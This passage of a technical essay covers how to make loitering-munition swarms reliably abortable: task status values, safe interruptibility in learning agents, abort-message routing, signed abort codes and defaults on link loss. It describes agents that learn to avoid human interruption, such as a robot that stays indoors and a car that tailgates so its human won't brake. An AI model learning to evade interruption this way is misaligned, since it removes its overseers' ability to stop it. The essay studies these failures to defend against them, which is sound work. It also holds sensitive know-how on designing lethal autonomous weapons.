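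In the same search-and-rescue design, each group keeps its own copy of the task list, and a group that loses contact with the rest elects its own leader and carries on. When the groups regain contact, their lists merge automatically. One list may show an attack on vehicle 3 while the other shows that the attack was cancelled, so designers have to decide beforehand that the merged list will keep the cancellation.

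None of this works on a munition that has not received the cancellation. In the benchmark by Lott and Honary, robots that don't receive the message that a target is finished may visit it again. That only wastes time, but a munition that misses a cancellation can hit the bus.

### Report an aborted unit differently from a lost one

An operator who tells a munition to come back may mean that the attack is wrong, or only that this munition has a failing battery and another should take its place. If both orders lead to the same message, the software cannot know whether to reassign the target. The status report needs at least four values:

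| Status | What happens to the task | What happens to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lost: no signal for a set time | Another unit may take it, subject to the limit on attacks below | The software removes it from the roster |
| Faulty but still flying | Another unit may take it | It gets an easier job, such as relaying signals, or returns |
| Recalled, task still valid | Another unit may take it | It returns |
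| Task cancelled | Nobody takes it | It breaks off and waits for orders or returns |

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* already distinguishes lost drones from faulty ones that can still fly. A military design would have to add the last two values. If an operator presses "abort" without specifying which is meant, the software should assume that the task is cancelled. Wrongly cancelling the task delays or prevents the attack, whereas wrongly reassigning it can kill the people on the bus.

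The status does not cover every case, because a munition may abort and then fall silent. If the others have received the cancellation, they leave the target alone regardless of what happened to C. If they have received neither the cancellation nor C's report, they cannot tell C from a munition that the enemy has shot down. Designers can limit the damage by letting the swarm reassign a search area by itself but requiring it to ask the operator before it sends a second munition to attack a target whose first attacker has fallen silent.

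This takes away some of the resilience that makes swarms attractive. In *Designing for Doctrine*, US Air Force captain Enloe argues that swarms should work from mission-type orders, which set a goal and leave the method to the aircraft, so that they can carry on despite losses and even without communication. Enloe also wants operators to be able to redirect a swarm in flight. Those two aims conflict when enemies jam the radio. If a second attack needs the operator's confirmation, an enemy who shoots down the first munition also protects the target until the link returns. Commanders might accept that delay on a road with civilian traffic but not against warships on the open sea, so the rule should be a setting they choose for each mission.

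### What a unit learns from being stopped

Engineers can write all these rules into a fixed program. A unit that learns by trial and error raises another problem, because being stopped changes the rewards it learns from.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its trainers only wanted to keep it dry and didn't mean to teach it to prefer sorting.

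"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes interruptions with three elements. An initiation function determines when the agent is interrupted, for example when a signal arrives or the robot is close to a cliff. An interruption policy determines what the agent does then, such as stopping or backing away. θ is the probability that the agent obeys. It starts below 1 because an agent that always stopped at the same place could never find out what lies beyond it, but θ has to rise toward 1 over time.

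A learning agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and interruption policy, there is such a schedule for θ that lets the agent learn to act in the long run as well as possible for a world without further interruptions. In the warehouse, such an agent would learn to go outside.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard methods. Both keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for taking an action a in a situation s. After each step, both move the entry for that action toward a new estimate:

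- Q-learning: r + γ × (the Q-value of the best action in the new situation)
- SARSA: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes in the new situation)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An interruption changes what the agent does next, so it directly affects SARSA's estimate. Q-learning uses the best next action even if somebody has forced the agent to take a different one.

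An example by Orseau and Armstrong shows that the learning algorithm can determine whether an agent avoids interruption. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, an agent can take a route with no interruptions and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. On a second route it can earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, but it passes a place where it loses that step's reward if interrupted. If the agent obeys the interruption at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75. SARSA learns this lower value and chooses the first route, while Q-learning learns the value of 2 and stays on the second.

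"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps exploring enough, and that SARSA is not. A modified version, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this with a small change: its estimate uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

Trainers can stop a safely interruptible munition without teaching it to avoid the places where they stop it. But it acts as if nobody will stop it again, so, like a utility-indifferent carrier, it has no reason to save battery for the flight home or otherwise prepare for a stop.

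### How one unit learns from another's interruptions

Making each unit safely interruptible by itself does not make a group safe. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car, and Bob is in the car behind, which cannot pass. Both cars are rewarded for speed and penalized slightly for driving too close to the car in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose by slowing down. Adam is then afraid to brake when he sees snow ahead, even though his brakes still work.

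Bob's car learned from the interruptions of Adam's car, even though nobody ever interrupted Bob's. The same could happen on practice flights if trainers avoided calling off a leader whenever a follower was close enough to collide with it. The followers might learn to fly close behind their leader, and the trainers would have fewer and fewer chances to stop it.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares what an agent learns with the best possible behavior. In a group, the best behavior for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic* safe interruptibility by what happens at each learning step. It has two conditions:

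1. There is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the agents still try every action in every situation again and again, without end.
2. Given the agents' current Q-values, the situation and the action, the probabilities for the next Q-values do not depend on θ.

Under the second condition, an agent learns the same thing from a given experience whether or not interruptions are possible. This guarantees less than the original definition, because interruptions can still make some experiences more common than others. If a group could attack equally well from the north or the south and trainers interrupted only northern approaches, the group might settle on the south. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

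Their Theorem 2 covers agents that see what every agent does and learn a value for each combination of actions. Such agents meet the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if θ affects neither the update nor the experience once the situation, the combined action and the Q-values are known. Q-learning is neutral, unlike ordinary SARSA. In the car example, Bob's car would record Adam's braking as part of the experience, so it would not attribute the lost speed to its own driving.

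If each of 20 munitions has five possible actions, the table must cover 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations for every situation. To avoid a table this large, designers often use independent learners, which record only their own actions and treat the other units as part of the surroundings.

Theorem 3 shows that independent Q-learners do not meet the definition, even in a game with two agents and two actions. Think of two munitions that earn 1 point if they approach from the same side, north or south, and 0 if they do not. An interruption sends the first munition north and the second south. Suppose the second already prefers the south. When the first goes north, it earns the point only if the second also goes north, and for that two things have to happen. The second must escape interruption, with probability 1 − θ. It must also explore, with probability ε, and happen to pick north, with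 probability one half. The chance that going north pays is therefore

(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε at 0.1, this probability is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 when θ is 0.9. The first munition has no information about the interruptions, so it learns that going north is rewarded a tenth as often. Both munitions use Q-learning, which would have been enough if either had been alone.

### Discard the interrupted steps

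The remedy is to exclude from training every step in which any agent was interrupted. In the game, the first munition would then learn only from steps in which neither munition was interrupted, and going north would be rewarded in 5 percent of them, whatever the value of θ. By Theorem 4, independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration meet the definition when interrupted steps are excluded.

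This works only if, after every step and before it learns, each agent receives a signal showing whether any agent was interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this assumption realistic because the agents already receive a reward and an observation at every step. That is true in a simulator, but in flight the signal has to travel by radio, and losing a few signals does surprising damage.

Suppose θ is 0.9, and take 100 steps in which the first munition is free to choose and goes north. The second is interrupted in 90 of them and free in 10. If all 90 interruption signals arrive, the first learns only from the 10 free steps, and going north is rewarded in 5 percent of those. If one signal in ten is lost, it also learns from 9 interrupted steps, in which going north is never rewarded. This lowers the rate to about 2.6 percent, roughly halving the learned value.

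A swarm can avoid this by not learning in flight. The munitions record what they do, and after they land, the trainers combine the records, mark the interrupted steps and update the software. If a record is missing because its munition crashed, the trainers can discard everything recorded from the moment they sent that munition an abort order.

Trainers should not discard a whole flight because it ended in an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can bias learning, and El Mhamdi and colleagues explain how. If trainers delete every step that leads into a certain place, the agent learns that its actions never take it there. The decision to discard a step therefore must not depend on how that step turned out. If trainers stop a munition whenever it comes within 300 meters of a village and then discard the entire flight, they also remove the evidence that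 a certain turn leads to the village.

A larger group also has to discard a larger share of its steps. If each of 20 munitions is interrupted in 5 percent of steps, independently of the others, only 36 percent of steps have no interruptions.

### What the proven schedule costs

The guarantees also require endless exploration, which conflicts with obeying every order. In one schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues give, the probability of obeying an interruption is

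θ = 1 − c′/ᵐ√n,

where m is the number of units, n is how often they have been in the same situation, and c′ is a constant no greater than 1. For 20 units and a million visits, the 20th root of n is about 2. With c′ at 1, the units still obey only about half of all interruptions. The schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove for a single agent uses the square root, which is 1,000, so that agent obeys 99.9 percent.

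The figure for 20 units is too favorable because the printed schedule contains an error. The proof requires that the chance of all units exploring without interruption shrink no faster than 1/n. With the 20th root, it shrinks like 1/n², so the proof no longer guarantees that the units keep trying every action. The 40th root corrects the error and matches the square root for one agent, but the units then obey only 29 percent of interruptions after a million visits.

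A smaller c′ makes the units more obedient but lowers the guaranteed rate of exploration. Halving c′ raises the 29 percent to about 65 percent and makes that rate a million times lower, because the rate includes a factor of c′ for each of the 20 units. Another schedule in the paper, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on the total number of steps t. With c′ at 1, it reaches 93 percent after a million steps for any number of units, but the exploration it guarantees is too slow to be of much practical use.

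These schedules are sufficient for the worst case, in which somebody tries to interrupt every unit at every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice. The proof offers little help to anyone who wants a swarm of 20 to obey every abort order, but it does not show that the swarm has to ignore half of them to learn.

A designer can avoid the conflict by letting the units explore in a simulator and requiring them to obey in real flights. Nobody is hurt if a simulated munition ignores an order, so in the simulator θ can follow any schedule, or the trainers can leave out interruptions. In real flights, θ has to be 1 from the first day. If the trainers always stop the munitions at the edge of a village, the munitions will never learn from real flights what lies beyond it, but that is a small loss.

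### Learning with neural networks

All these proofs concern tables with a separate entry for each situation and action. A swarm with cameras meets too many situations for a table and would use a neural network, which applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues left this case to future work. They warned that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push the agents into, and they suggested, but did not test, training it more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

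The learning method also affects whether units learn to work around an abort. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO, a widely used policy-search method, learns from the behavior the agent is currently following, as SARSA does, so trainers should expect a similar bias until they have checked for it. To check, they can train one swarm with interruptions and another without, then compare where the units fly, how closely they follow each other and how often they are in places where a trainer could safely stop them.

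Discarding interrupted steps can even make a learned takeover more likely. A munition trained this way has never learned from a step in which a teammate was aborted, but it has probably learned from many simulated crashes to cover for a missing munition. When a teammate turns away from a bus, a crash may be the most similar case in its training. Trainers should therefore treat a cancelled task as an ordinary event and keep those steps in the training data. The munitions' inputs need to include the cancellation, and the training reward must penalize an attack on a cancelled target no matter which munition carries it out.

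## Get a genuine order to every unit

A munition can leave a cancelled target alone only if the abort order reaches it. An operator can send the order down the chain of command, broadcast it directly to every machine, or flood it through the swarm, with each unit repeating it to everything in range.

### Compare the routes

Suppose each radio link delivers a message 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. An order sent down the chain crosses 21 links: one to the carrier, four to the leaders and 16 to the followers. All 20 munitions receive it only if all 21 transmissions succeed, and the probability of that is 0.95²¹, or about 34 percent. Each leader is two links from the operator and each follower is three, so the order reaches 4 × 0.95² + 16 × 0.95³ = 17.3 munitions on average.

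The failures behind that average come in clusters. If the carrier misses the order, all 20 munitions carry on, and if a leader misses it, that leader's five do. In about 23 percent of aborts, at least one whole group of five never receives the order.

With a direct broadcast, each munition depends on a single link. The order reaches 19 munitions on average, and all 20 in 36 percent of aborts. But the operator may be tens of kilometers away, and the munitions fly low between hills, so the direct link will often be weaker than the others. If it delivers only 70 percent of messages, 14 munitions receive the order on average, and all 20 receive it in fewer than one in a thousand aborts.

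Flooding gives each munition many chances to receive the order. If all the units are in range of one another, a munition that misses the carrier's transmission can still receive the order from any of about 19 others. Almost all the remaining risk is in the link from the operator to the carrier. A munition in a side valley might have only three neighbors in range, but if all three repeat the order, it misses all three transmissions only once in 8,000 times.

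| Route, with 95 percent delivery per link | All 20 munitions receive the order | Munitions reached on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 34% | 17.3 |
| Direct broadcast | 36% | 19 |
| Chain and direct broadcast together | 94% | 19.9 |
| Flooding that starts at the carrier | 95% | 19 |
| Chain, with each message sent three times | 99.7% | Almost 20 |

Two mediocre routes work well together because a leader that receives the operator's broadcast can forward it even if the carrier received nothing. In theory, repetition works even better, since three independent attempts cut the failure rate of each link from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000.

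An enemy who jams the operator's link to the carrier reduces the chain's 99.7 percent to zero, however often the operator repeats the order. Flooding that starts at the carrier fails too. A second route helps only if the same jammer cannot block it. A Hoover Institution note on drone swarms suggests light, since narrow optical beams are much harder to jam than radio. It describes one valuable drone directing many cheap ones, each with a simple optical receiver that adds very little to its price. Optical links between flying drones are still at an early stage, and cloud or smoke can block them, so they would supplement radio.

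Flooding has drawbacks. *Traffic Simulation in Ad Hoc Network of Flying UAVs* (2026), which models 20 drones, warns that messages collide when many drones transmit at once. Designers can reduce this by having each unit wait a short random time before it repeats the order. Data volume matters less, because an abort order takes perhaps a hundred bytes. If all 21 machines send it three times, they transmit about six kilobytes in total. By comparison, *SwarmUpdate* (2025) found that passing software updates from neighbor to neighbor used up to 8.3 megabytes per drone when failures were frequent, 73 percent more than the paper's hierarchical method in a swarm of 20. A more serious problem is that every transmission helps the enemy locate the sender, which still has to fly home.

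### Use field measurements in place of 95 percent

Small drones can have far worse links than the example assumes. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight quadcopters outdoors with light, low-power radios. On average, each drone received about 60 percent of the messages it should have. At that rate, an order sent once down the running example's chain would reach about five munitions on average, and it would reach all 20 in one of every 46,000 aborts.

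Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages over one link, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one arrives. Across all 21 links, five attempts per link reach the whole swarm 81 percent of the time, and ten reach it 99.8 percent of the time. Better radios would need fewer attempts, but the researchers rejected them because their higher power use would severely shorten the flights.

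These calculations assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, but on real links they don't. McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, found that data rates fluctuated strongly even between hovering drones. In two trials less than 15 minutes apart, their software settled on a best receiver setting in one but not in the other. Suppose each link works perfectly 95 percent of the time and is otherwise dead for ten seconds at a stretch. Three attempts within one second will then nearly always all succeed or all fail, and the chance of reaching all 20 munitions stays near 34 percent. Attempts should therefore be seconds apart where time allows, and use different frequencies and routes.

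An abort order can arrive too late, and the time available is often short. To pull out of a dive from 210 meters, a munition must receive the order within 2.5 seconds if it dives vertically, or within 8.8 seconds if it dives at 30 degrees. These limits include the operator's reaction time.

*AirSwarm* (2025) measured the delay of commands to a small drone hovering ten meters from its Wi-Fi transmitter. The delay averaged 26 milliseconds and never exceeded 66. In the flights by Phillips and colleagues, average delays were between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and the slowest message took 2.8 seconds. The table adds up the delays over the three links to a follower.

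| Link | Delay over three links | Left for the operator in a vertical dive | Left in a 30-degree dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AirSwarm*, slowest command | 0.2 s | 2.3 s | 8.6 s |
| Phillips and colleagues, average | 0.9 to 1.8 s | 0.7 to 1.6 s | 7.0 to 7.9 s |
| Phillips and colleagues, slowest message on every link | 8.3 s | None | 0.5 s |

A direct broadcast crosses one link instead of three. Even the slowest message would then leave the operator about six seconds in the shallow dive, though it would still arrive too late in the vertical dive.

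A satellite could provide a second route, and its delay is tolerable. In *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (2026) measured round trips at an Airbus site near Munich of about 5 milliseconds between drones, 30 over a private 5G network and 150 to 200 over a satellite. An order travels one way, so the satellite adds about a tenth of a second. Reconnecting is the bigger problem, because it took a few seconds on the first two links and a few minutes on the satellite. A backup link therefore has to be open before anyone needs it.

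Combining several links into one connection can also delay an urgent order. The software that Baltaci and colleagues tested kept the drone connected as long as one link worked, but it delivered data strictly in sequence, so data from the fast link had to wait for older data from the slow one. An abort order could be stuck behind old video. The sender should put a separate copy of an abort order on every link, and each munition should act on the first copy to arrive. Where video and orders share a link, orders should go first, as in *AQUILA* (Huang and Rao, 2025). An order then waits at most for earlier orders and the packet already being sent.

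### Each munition can stop alone

A famous puzzle seems to rule out reliable orders over unreliable links. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends a confirmation, but it may also get lost, so B waits for a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

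*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, proves that no number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan works and needs as few delivered messages as possible. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used as few as possible. A plan with no messages also fails, because B would not know about the attack. *Common knowledge revisited*, by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), states that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

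An abort avoids this problem because a munition that stops alone does not lose a battle. It leaves one fewer attacker, whatever the other 19 do. Each munition can therefore stop as soon as it receives a genuine order, without knowing whether any other has received one. Designers should not make a follower check with its leader first, because that would remove this advantage. They must also make sure that stopping alone is safe, for example by giving each munition its own circling altitude so that it cannot pull up into a neighbor.

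If every message can get lost, no protocol can guarantee that the order arrives. Acknowledgements, which a later section covers, can get lost too.

After a partial abort in which 17 munitions turn away, the other three may still hit a bus, while most of the launchers survive and their crews know they are under attack. The greatest danger may come from people believing that the attack is over. A rescue team that drives to the buses because the operator has called off the strike could arrive at the same time as the last three munitions. The operator should still send the order, but nobody should assume the road is safe just because the operator sent it.

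### Let relays carry orders they cannot forge

Flooding works only if units accept orders from any neighbor, and an enemy transmitter can pose as a neighbor. Some experimental systems have no defense against this. McManus and colleagues say that the basic version of their C2Stack software includes no security protocols and may be vulnerable to forged messages, injected data and deliberate overloading.

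The simplest defense is a secret key that all 21 machines share, but it is a poor choice for loitering munitions, which come down in enemy territory by design. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag for each order, and the receiver uses the same key to check the tag. Any machine that can check a tag can therefore also produce one. If the enemy recovers a single munition intact, they may extract the key and forge orders to all the others.

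The operator digitally signs the order with a private key that never leaves the ground station, and each munition checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the public key can't create signatures, capturing a munition doesn't help the enemy forge orders. Even an untrusted unit can pass on the signed order, because changing a single character makes the signature invalid.

A one-time code is even simpler:

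1. Before takeoff, the ground station picks a long random number, x.
2. It computes h = H(x), where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each munition carries h, but not x.
3. To abort, the operator broadcasts x. Each munition computes H(x), compares the result with h, stops if they match, and repeats x to its neighbors.

An enemy who captures a munition finds h but cannot work out x from it. Once the operator broadcasts x, everyone knows it, but it can only mean "stop" and only on this mission, so an enemy who repeats it helps the operator.

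A one-time code is less flexible than a signature. Separate codes for the whole swarm, each group and each munition come to 25, and none of them could cancel the attack on vehicle 3 alone, because nobody knew before takeoff that there would be a vehicle 3. A signed order can name any task, but an enemy can record it and replay it, so each order needs a mission number, a sequence number and a time. Huang and Rao use sequence numbers and timestamps so that a drone discards old commands. A sensible design would use signatures for individual tasks and keep a one-time code for stopping everything, since a program that only compares two numbers is easy to test thoroughly.

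### Plan for units that withhold the order

A signature cannot make a relay pass an order on, and a hacked or faulty unit may drop it. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) reports that its protocol delivered 92 percent of messages under normal conditions, but 70 percent when some drones dropped messages they should have forwarded. Two rival protocols delivered 59 and 55 percent. Repeating the order does not help a munition whose only relay drops every copy.

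*The Byzantine Generals Problem* adds traitors to the story of the two generals. If up to f units may block messages, an abort order needs f + 1 routes to each munition, no two of which share a unit. Each blocker can then close only one route, so at least one stays open. With only f routes, a blocker on each would close them all.

This count assumes that relays cannot forge orders. If they could, a munition would have to follow the majority of copies and would need 2f + 1 routes, so that f + 1 true copies would outnumber f false ones. Signatures therefore reduce the number of routes needed by f, which in a swarm may mean f fewer aircraft.

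In the running example, each follower has one route, through the carrier and its own leader, so f is zero and a single bad unit can block the order. Adding a link to a second leader is not enough, because both leaders get their orders from the same carrier. To tolerate one blocker, the follower needs a second route that avoids both the carrier and its own leader, perhaps through another relay aircraft. The operator's direct broadcast is especially valuable because it doesn't pass through any other unit, so captured relays can't stop it, however many there are.

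The count covers only blocking by units. A jammer near a munition can block every route that uses the same frequency, even if the routes share no aircraft.

Where many units are in range of one another, it also helps to send the order to several of them at once. *A Lightweight Approach for State Machine Replication* (2025) proves a similar result for networks of servers that pass commands to one another at random. Once a command has reached a small number of servers, which grows only with the logarithm of the total, it spreads exponentially fast to every server that an adversary is not blocking. The theorem is about large networks and gives no figure for 20 drones, but it suggests that an operator should send the order to several munitions as well as the carrier.

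### Make it easy to stop and hard to resume

As with cancelled tasks, stopping an attack should require less authority than resuming it, because a mistaken stop can make the attack fail, but a mistaken resumption can kill people.

Engineers already follow this rule in other systems. In the flights by Phillips and colleagues, any drone that predicted a collision braked and hovered without asking permission, but resumed its mission only after an all-clear from the ground station, which had its own radio link to each drone. The drones detected all 140 of the researchers' attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes robots that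 stop as soon as the driver releases a button but, after an automatic stop, can restart only once a researcher clears a lock.

For the twenty munitions, the rule might look like this:

- Any machine may stop itself.
- The operator, the operator's commander and an observer with a view of the road may each stop the whole swarm. Each has a separate key, so the munitions can record who gave the order.
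- Only the operator may resume, with the commander's confirmation and a new signed order that names the target.

A munition should not be able to stop the others on its own authority, because an enemy who captured one could then stop them all. The number of people with a key should also be limited, because if each of ten people wrongly stopped 1 percent of missions, the swarm would lose nearly 10 percent of its missions to mistakes.

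Stop and resume orders can arrive out of sequence, particularly when flooding sends copies along different routes. Each stop should therefore have a number, and a resume order should list the stops it lifts. Suppose the operator issues stop 7, the observer issues stop 8, and the operator then lifts stop 7. The munitions stay stopped because nobody has lifted stop 8. If a late copy of stop 7 arrives afterward, they ignore it because that stop has already been lifted.

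Resuming can also bring back the two generals problem. If an attack works only when several munitions strike together, each would need to know that the others had received the resume order. Fagin and colleagues show that a shared clock solves this when every message is sure to arrive within a known time, but delivery over a jammed radio link has no such guarantee. In that case, the operator should plan a new attack with the munitions known to be available.

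### The case against recall

The oldest objection to a recall function is that the enemy might use it. US officers made this argument about nuclear missiles. Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if one flew off course. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes Eric Schlosser's account that the Strategic Air Command refused to put the same device on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. Thomas Power, an early head of the command, warned that a recall function would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon.

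The argument is powerful even if such a theft is unlikely. Shooting down a hundred missiles takes at least a hundred successful interceptions, but a stolen recall code might stop them all at once. The owner would probably discover the theft only after launch, when it was too late to respond. A deterrent also loses some of its force as soon as an enemy merely believes it has the code. The former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy summed up the political difficulty: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Some of these dangers are worse for drone makers, since an enemy can collect crashed munitions and record their radio traffic every day.

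The physicist who quotes Bundy answered the objection in detail. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a missile launched by accident, yet the United States had built nothing that could do so. Frankel proposed several layers of protection:

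- The destruct code is a random number, so an enemy who intercepts one code learns nothing about the next.
- The missile accepts only a few attempts. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy with 100 guesses would succeed about once in 43 million times.
- Separate centers store the codes for different missiles, so one spy cannot disarm the whole force. The owner can also split a code into m parts, any n of which are enough to reconstruct it.
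- A second code, the "disable code," permanently switches off the recall function once the decision to attack is irrevocable.

Frankel concluded that national security provided no scientific, cryptographic or logical ground for rejecting recall. StrategyPage (2001) later reported that former senator Sam Nunn had proposed self-destruct devices for the nuclear missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries. Allen and Levin argue that modern cryptography has strengthened the case for recall, partly because crews could load new codes immediately before launch. As of 2024, the United States still had no way to recall a nuclear missile.

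Frankel's answer to the threat of a stolen code is convincing, but a swarm can improve on it. Frankel's missile stores the code itself, so a spy who reads its memory can destroy that missile. Storing only a hash of the code removes this weakness but requires a longer code, because an enemy who captures a munition can test guesses against the hash on a computer, with no limit on attempts. A fast computer could try all 4.3 billion 32-bit codes within seconds. A 128-bit code is long enough to prevent this.

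Splitting the code suits missiles better than munitions. Suppose that three people each hold a part and any two parts are enough. If each part has a 1 percent chance of being stolen and each person a 95 percent chance of being reachable, the enemy has a 0.03 percent chance of getting the code, instead of 1 percent if one person held it all. The owner can use it 99.3 percent of the time instead of 95. But two people have to act, which they may manage during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight but not during a munition's five-second dive. In a swarm, split codes are better reserved for orders to resume.

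The disable code would be a mistake in a swarm. It removes the last doubt about a missile attack that nobody intends to call off, but the operator of the swarm over the valley road needs the abort because new information can arrive at any moment. The code would also create the unstoppable subunit that the earlier sections were meant to exclude.

A false recall also does less harm with a loitering munition than with a missile. Frankel wanted the missile visibly destroyed, because disarming it would not reassure the country it was flying toward. For cruise missiles, Frankel also considered having the missile disarm its warhead, turn toward an uninhabited area and climb to where others could see it. A loitering munition can circle first, so an enemy who forges an abort gains only a few minutes before the operator notices and resumes the attack. Jamming could often achieve as much with less effort.

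Even with codes, a flaw in the software that checks them could open every munition of that type to the enemy, and Allen and Levin assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. A thief who steals the operator's private key can also give orders that look genuine. Using new keys for each mission limits the damage from that theft to one swarm and one day, but a software flaw lasts until somebody finds and fixes it. These risks are a good reason to keep the abort receiver simple and have outsiders attack it in tests. They hardly justify leaving it out, because the operator would then be unable to save the buses even when no enemy was interfering.

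The ability to recall a weapon may also tempt people to launch it too readily. Frankel mentions the worry that a president might "play chicken" with missiles that could still be called back, but thinks history makes this unlikely. Drone operators make such decisions far more often than presidents do, and under less scrutiny. An operator who is unsure about a column of vehicles may release the munitions anyway, expecting to be able to abort. If the abort order goes down the chain once, with 95 percent delivery per link, at least one unit will miss it about two times in three.

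## Decide what a unit does when it hears nothing

Suppose a munition over the valley road has received nothing for 40 seconds. The operator may be content with the attack and have sent nothing. A jammer may be blocking an abort order. Or the carrier, which relays the operator's messages, may have crashed. The munition's software cannot distinguish these cases, so its designers have to choose one response for all of them.

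Munitions that keep attacking when they hear nothing can't be aborted once the link is lost, whether because of an enemy, a hill or a broken radio. Having them stop when they hear nothing solves this problem, but it also lets an enemy with a jammer call off the attack.

### What drones do now when the link fails

Current drones differ in what they do when they lose contact. By default, aircraft from the Dutch company DeltaQuad fly home ("Return mode") once the telemetry link has been down for 60 seconds, according to the manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* and the manual for a sister model. Users can select other actions.

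Ukraine's security service, the SBU, chose the opposite for its attack on Russian bombers in June 2025. Trucks carried 117 FPV drones to places near the airfields, and pilots steered them over mobile phone networks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a preplanned route. The warhead then went off automatically on contact with a designated target. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, with keeping the drones on course when pilots temporarily lost contact. Janes counted 12 destroyed aircraft in videos and satellite images, while the SBU claimed 41 hit. Neither total shows how many were hit by drones that had lost contact.

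Drones released from a carrier aircraft may have no link to an operator. The Ukrainian Gogol-M flies about 300 kilometers and releases two FPV drones, which can then operate independently for another 10 to 20 kilometers, a company representative told Janes. According to Espreso, the carrier typically turns back while its drones find and strike predefined targets without constant input from an operator. The drones can also land and wait for a target, so one left beside a runway could attack long after anyone last considered whether it should.

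The makers have a practical reason for this independence, which is that a carrier hundreds of kilometers away risks losing all contact with its operator. Line-of-sight radio may reach only a few miles at low altitude, and an enemy can jam satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv, we have a problem* describes communication as the main problem for everyone who flies such carriers and autonomy as one answer. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) recounts an interview in which the commander of Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit called a "lock-on-target" feature the most promising addition to carrier-launched drones.

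### Five possible defaults

| In silence, the munition... | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Jamming cannot stop the attack | Jamming can stop the abort |
| Holds, circling away from the road | It can resume if contact returns | It uses battery and stays exposed to enemy fire |
| Returns | The owner gets it back, and the attack ends safely | A brief fault ends its mission, and it may lead the enemy to the recovery area |
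| Disarms | Its warhead does not explode, wherever it comes down | It can still kill by impact, and the enemy may recover it intact |
| Continues only against approved targets | Jamming cannot protect a target that the operator has already checked | The approval may be out of date |

Holding works better if the munition also tries to restore contact, for example by climbing or by flying back to where it last had a signal. Other drones can help. *Increasing Operational Resiliency of UAV Swarms* (Phadke and Medrano, 2023) describes a swarm in which each drone regularly transmits its position and battery level. When one falls silent, another searches for it and tries to reconnect. This succeeded in 40 to 60 percent of real and simulated flights, so drones still need a default for the rest of the flight when reconnection fails.

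Continuing only against approved targets is the most attractive compromise for something like a parked bomber, because it will still be the same target ten minutes later. But on the valley road, the operator approved the column before the buses joined it, so a munition following this rule would attack an approved target and kill the evacuees.

How long an approval stays good depends on how often operators change their minds and how bad a wrong attack would be. In the receiver example, the mission was worth 100 points, or five for each of the twenty munitions, and each munition that kept attacking after an abort cost 50. If holding scores zero, carrying on is worthwhile only while the chance p of having missed an abort satisfies

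5 × (1 − p) > 50 × p,

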